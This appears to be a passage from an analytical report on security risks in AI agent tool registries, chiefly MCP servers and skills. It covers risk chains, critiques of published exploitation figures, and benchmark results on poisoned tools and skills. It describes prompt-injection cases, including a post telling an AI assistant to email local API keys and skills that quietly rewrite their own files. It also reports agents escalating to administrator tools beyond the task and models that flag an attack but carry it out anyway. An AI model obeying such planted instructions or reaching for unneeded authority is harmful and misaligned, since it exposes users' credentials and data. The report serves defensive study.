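Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Registry studies measure only parts of this chain:

| Link | What registry studies show | What else we would need |
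|---|---|---|
| Someone installs a harmful or exploitable tool | How many such tools are listed | Reliable install counts |
| The agent uses it | Nothing | Usage logs from hosts |
| The model goes along | Nothing | Experiments on models |
| The agent holds authority worth abusing | What the tool's code can do | The credentials and files users actually give their agents |
| Nobody stops it | Nothing | Host settings and incident records |

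An example with invented numbers shows how the links interact. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of having a malicious skill installed, a 50% chance of using it, a 20% chance of obeying it, a 50% chance of being able to reach something valuable, and an 80% chance that nobody intervenes. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.12%. If the agent obeyed 0.4% of the time instead of 20%, the risk would fall to 0.0024%.

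Some attacks don't depend on every link. The fake exchange servers that Apiiro found ran their malware as soon as the agent started them, so neither the agent's choice of tool nor the model's judgment could prevent the damage. With the same invented numbers, removing those two links raises the risk from 0.12% to 1.2%. A flaw in a non-malicious tool adds a link, because an attacker has to get harmful input to the tool.

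### Harmless tools that add up to a leak

An agent can leak private data even if none of its tools are malicious. Some skills can read strangers' content, read private data and send data out, but an agent can also get these three capabilities from a combination of tools.

In an example from *Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the two Zhao teams discussed earlier), a user asks an agent for recent social media posts about MCP. One post instructs any AI assistant to run a "routine diagnostic" by reading a local settings file that holds API keys and emailing it to the attacker. If the host doesn't ask for confirmation, the user sees only the posts.

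To find out how common the necessary tools are, the researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and the researchers checked its answers. They then had Cursor run the relevant tools to confirm what they could do:

| Capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside content | 487 (4.0%) | 128 (9.4%) |
| Reads private data | 406 (3.3%) | 155 (11.4%) |
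| Sends data out | 190 (1.6%) | 96 (7.1%) |
| At least one of these | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The 27.2% counts servers by what they can do, whether or not they have a flaw. An email server counts simply because it can send email. The counts are also probably too low, since about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to get, and others needed complicated software around them.

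Only two servers could support the whole attack alone, but users combine servers. A random set of three servers from this collection would have all three capabilities about 1% of the time, a set of five about 4%, and a set of ten about 21%. Real users don't pick at random, and a sensible office setup of a web reader, a file reader and an email tool has all three capabilities. Coding agents often come with tools for reading files and running commands, so they may need only one more server or none.

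Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains from popular tools and tried each ten times in Cursor. Nine leaked data at least once, and three did so in six to eight of their ten trials. The tenth, which combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming record collections, never leaked data, apparently because nothing naturally led the model from one tool to the next.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of host. The researchers tried one chain 45 times with each of several models, across three hosts and three wordings. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 35 times.

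### Where the 92% figure comes from

The best-known figures for combinations of servers are much higher. Pynt (2025), an API security company, reported an "exploitation risk" of 9% for one MCP server and 36% for two. Its later summary gives 52% for three servers and 92% for ten, and *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the research, gives 71% for five.

In the underlying study, Pynt judged whether each of 281 popular MCP setups had a sensitive capability and whether it processed input from an untrusted source. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* reports that 72% had a sensitive capability, 13% processed untrusted input, and 9% had both traits. Pynt called a setup high-risk if it had both.

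The numbers strongly suggest that Pynt's risk figures were calculated rather than observed, although its announcement says that 52% of three-server systems "were found to be at high risk". The DeepLearning.AI article calls the figures estimates and notes that Yosef didn't disclose the method.

If each server independently has a chance *p* of creating a problem, the chance of at least one problem among *n* servers is:

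1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.2, this gives 36% for two servers and 89% for ten, close to Pynt's figures. It gives 20% for one server instead of 9%, because it ignores that a single server must have both traits, while two servers can each supply one.

A slightly longer formula fixes this and reproduces all five figures. Suppose that 72% of servers have *only* a sensitive capability, 13% *only* take untrusted input, 9% do both, and the remaining 6% do neither. Then 78% of servers take no untrusted input and 19% have no sensitive capability. The chance that *n* randomly chosen servers have both traits between them is:

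1 − 0.78^*n* − 0.19^*n* + 0.06^*n*

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Simple formula, *p* = 0.2 | Longer formula, separate groups | Longer formula, overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 49% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 67% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 89% | 92% | 75% |

Pynt's five figures match random draws so closely that they were probably calculated rather than observed. They match only if the 72%, 13% and 9% are separate groups, but Pynt describes the 9% as servers that combine the other two traits, which would make them part of both the 72% and the 13%. If that description is accurate, the correct figures are in the last column. Either Pynt described its groups loosely, or the calculation counted the 9% twice.

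Whichever column is right, the percentages are the chance that a random set of servers contains both traits, where a "sensitive capability" can be as ordinary as a basic file operation. They aren't probabilities of an attack, because they don't account for whether anyone attacks or whether the model follows the attacker's instructions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, nevertheless wrote that ten MCP plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation".

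Pynt saw a crafted email lead an agent to run code in one setup, and a Slack message do the same in another. These cases show that such attacks can work in practice, but Pynt doesn't report how many setups it attacked or how often the attacks failed.

### Twenty skills at 0.16% each

The simple formula suits malicious tools better, because one malicious skill can do harm without help from another. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and an agent installs 20 at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is:

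1 − (1 − 0.0016)^20 ≈ 3.2%

At the 0.95% malware rate that researchers confirmed on ClawHub in April 2026, an agent choosing 20 skills would have a 17% chance of picking at least one malicious skill. The risk would be much lower if the registry had removed its known malware.

This calculation treats every skill as a separate random draw, which is unrealistic in several ways. For example, skills often come in sets. If an agent's 20 skills came from four publishers, and each publisher was either wholly honest or wholly malicious, there would be only four draws. With 0.16% of publishers malicious, the chance of having at least one malicious skill would be about 0.6%.

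Agents also tend to install the same popular tools. Imagine 1,000 companies that each install 20 skills. If they choose independently, about 32 of them will probably end up with a malicious skill. If they all install the same 20, and popular skills are as likely to be malicious as any others, there is a 97% chance that none is affected and a 3% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is 32 companies either way, but independent choices would almost never affect all 1,000 at once.

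The 0.16% also counts every listing equally, but popular tools may be safer or more dangerous than average. They get more scrutiny, which should make them safer, but attackers also gain more by compromising them. An attacker who took over one widely used server would barely change the share of malicious listings, yet could reach more agents than through hundreds of obscure skills.

### Whether models obey poisoned tools

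Laboratory tests measure the third link best, and the results vary widely between models. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. Each agent was connected to a malicious server and a legitimate one that provided tools for files and web requests. A shared folder contained a secret. The user made an ordinary request, and the researchers checked whether the agent followed the malicious server's instructions, for example by sending the secret to an address the researchers controlled.

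They combined the models with 45 attacks and 12 frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools. (One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain interface, as a baseline.) Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
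| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the researchers' address in only 12% of the successes, or about 2.8% of all completed tests. These figures understate the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent sent its data to a tool on the malicious server itself. The tool was a dummy that only recorded the call, but a real attacker would have received whatever the agent sent.

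The frameworks added almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read their code and found that none checks tool descriptions for attacks. Nine had attack success rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI, one of the exceptions, did better mainly because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks. The researchers reported the problem to four vendors, and all four rejected the reports.

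According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably. The July results don't show a simple trend in either direction. Anthropic's newest models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is the effort each company puts into safety training.

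The low rates for the best models may not hold against a determined attacker. The 45 attacks are fixed, and many adapt published techniques that developers could have trained against. An attacker can try new wordings on a particular model until one works.

Models are also much more likely to follow the instructions in a poisoned skill than in a poisoned tool, at least in the available tests. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 879 attacks into 71 skills, using a coding agent to fit each attack into the skill's normal workflow. When the harmful content was in the skill from the start, the attack success rate ranged from 27.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 86.3% with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.5, it was 81.4%, compared with 12.4% for the poisoned tools in the July test.

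The attacks differ too much to compare directly, but a plausible reason for the gap is that an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so a harmful step looks like part of the task. Agents also tend to run a skill's scripts without reading them, so training a model to spot suspicious text doesn't help much.

Ning and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 seemed more resistant than it was because it often never opened the poisoned file. The attack success rate was 27.4% overall, but 41.3% when the model did open the file. An agent that reads its skills more thoroughly could therefore be easier to attack.

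Other tests also find large differences between models:

| Test | Where the attack was | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-Inject, as summarized in *SkillSecurer* (2026) | Skill files | 7–17% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 57–83% (Gemini models) |
| *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) | Skill files | 68–77% (Qwen Code) | About 96% (Gemini CLI) |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) | Content the agent read | 9.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 66.2% (GPT-5.2) |

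The Gemini CLI and Qwen Code figures include runs in which the agent only indicated that it would run the harmful command. In the DTap test, a small open model from OpenAI did better than GPT-5.2 partly because it couldn't process enough text to detect the planted instructions.

### Reaching for more power than the task needs

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker if it chooses a more powerful tool than the task requires. This affects the fourth link because an agent that habitually picks the administrator's tool exposes more authority to any later mistake or attack.

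*FORTIS* tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. In the first test, the model chose one of 20 skills. Several skills could often do the job, but some were more powerful than others. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. In the second test, the model received a skill with its written limits and chose tools to carry it out. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4.

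The models chose the wrong skill 3% to 17% of the time when the request made clear what authority was needed, but failed 75% to 87% of the time when the wording implied a broader scope than the task needed.

The scoring makes the second set of results look worse than they are. A model failed if it picked any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless extra one, and empty answers also counted as failures. The models saw no privilege labels and were not told to use as little privilege as possible. The benchmark measures how models behave by default, which is still how many people use them.

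*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether labels and instructions help. It used 544 scenarios with three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, any of which could finish the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which keeps a record of the change, or edit the company database directly.

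Each ordinary tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it and worked the second time. The researchers counted how often an agent called a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Among the five larger models, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.4% for Qwen3.5.

Adding a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool reduced this early escalation in every model that did it more than rarely. But several models only escalated later instead. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 escalated early in only 18% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87%. With labels, DeepSeek-v3.2 escalated early less often, but the share of scenarios in which it ever used a powerful tool rose from 63% to 71%.

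Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after errors. With both, the share of scenarios that Qwen3.5 completed without a powerful tool rose from 19% to 51%. Because the model still did not do this in about half of the scenarios, Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels to supplement hard limits on what an agent can do. Someone other than the tool's developer also has to provide the labels, because a developer could describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

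Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious, but as a result it completed only 20% of the tasks without labels or instructions. It usually failed because it tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors. A user who was present could tell it to try again, but one who left it running overnight would find the work unfinished in the morning and might be tempted to switch to a less careful model.

### What changes when nobody is watching

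Automatic approval removes the most obvious chance to stop an attack. Li and Gao found two versions of auto-run in the hosts they studied. One lets every tool on every connected server run without approval, while the other covers only tools the user has selected. With the second, a user can let the agent read files on its own but still require approval before it sends email or runs commands.

A person can also notice warnings that the agent ignores. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the instruction as an attack in its written output but carried it out anyway. Someone reading the output as it appeared might have stopped the attack, but if the agent were running unattended, the warning would only be logged.

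Supervision has limits too. In the SkillHarm tests, agents still completed the user's original task in 48% of the successful attacks that used a fixed payload, so a user who checked only the result in those cases would see nothing wrong.

When an agent installs its own tools, the number of installs can be larger and harder to predict. The earlier 3.2% estimate assumed 20 skills, but an agent that looks for a new one whenever it gets stuck might install hundreds. At a rate of 0.16%, about 430 random installs would give it an even chance of picking up a malicious skill. The agent's choices may also be worse than random, because attackers write descriptions and fake popularity to get their tools chosen. In Island's tests, for example, assistants recommended malicious repositories.

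Approving a tool gives little assurance when automatic updates can change its description afterward. Li and Gao also found that hosts don't independently check the model's choice of tool. If the model calls a tool that no longer exists but still appears in the conversation history, the host will try to run it. More of these outdated entries can build up during a long unattended session.

A skill can change without an update from its publisher. In one group of SkillHarm attacks, the first task ran normally while a script quietly rewrote other files in the skill. The harm came only when the agent used the skill again. These attacks succeeded between 9.4% and 69.3% of the time. Agents also refused these delayed attacks much less often than ordinary ones, probably because neither step looked dangerous by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused only 2.1% of the delayed attacks, compared with 25.3% of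 the ordinary ones.

Agents that run for longer also give attackers more attempts. Even a model that falls for only 1.5% of attacks would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one if it met 100 different ones, assuming the attacks succeed independently. Repeating the same attack should add less risk. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice, 93.5% of the individual tests had the same outcome both times, which suggests that a model that resists a particular attack once will usually resist it again.

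Finally, an unattended agent has to handle errors alone. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in 70% to 88% of scenarios when there were temporary errors, but in 6% to 8% without them. A brief outage can be enough to lead an agent to bypass the normal safeguards, even with no attacker involved.

### Is this worse than ordinary software?

There is a good case that agent tools are no riskier than ordinary software packages, or not much riskier. Programmers have installed strangers' packages for decades, and the code studies gave no good evidence that MCP servers have more flaws than those packages. The flaws are mostly familiar, and familiar fixes work on them. Rapid7, a security company that measured what running MCP servers expose, concludes that "AI requires adaptation, not reinvention."

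The evidence on malicious tools is also less alarming than the headlines suggest. A handful of publishers account for most confirmed malicious skills, registries have removed most of those skills, and investigators have documented few victims. In the July tests, the best models resisted nearly all the published attacks. If harm requires several unlikely events, the probability that all of them occur can be very small.

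The case for alarm rests mainly on the later links. An ordinary package runs its own code and usually can't make the rest of the system misuse other packages. In an agent, text from one tool can redirect all the others, so the agent's total authority matters more than any single tool's. Companies also give agents more authority as they become more capable. Agents that use the same model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds wording that works on a popular model can use it against all of them.

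The low number of known victims is only weak reassurance, because it comes from a period when many people still approved their agents' actions one by one.

On balance, the share of bad tools in registries justifies, by itself, about as much caution as programmers already take with packages from npm or PyPI. An agent with auto-run, email access and permission to install its own tools calls for more caution, even if bad tools are only as common in every registry as bad packages are on npm.
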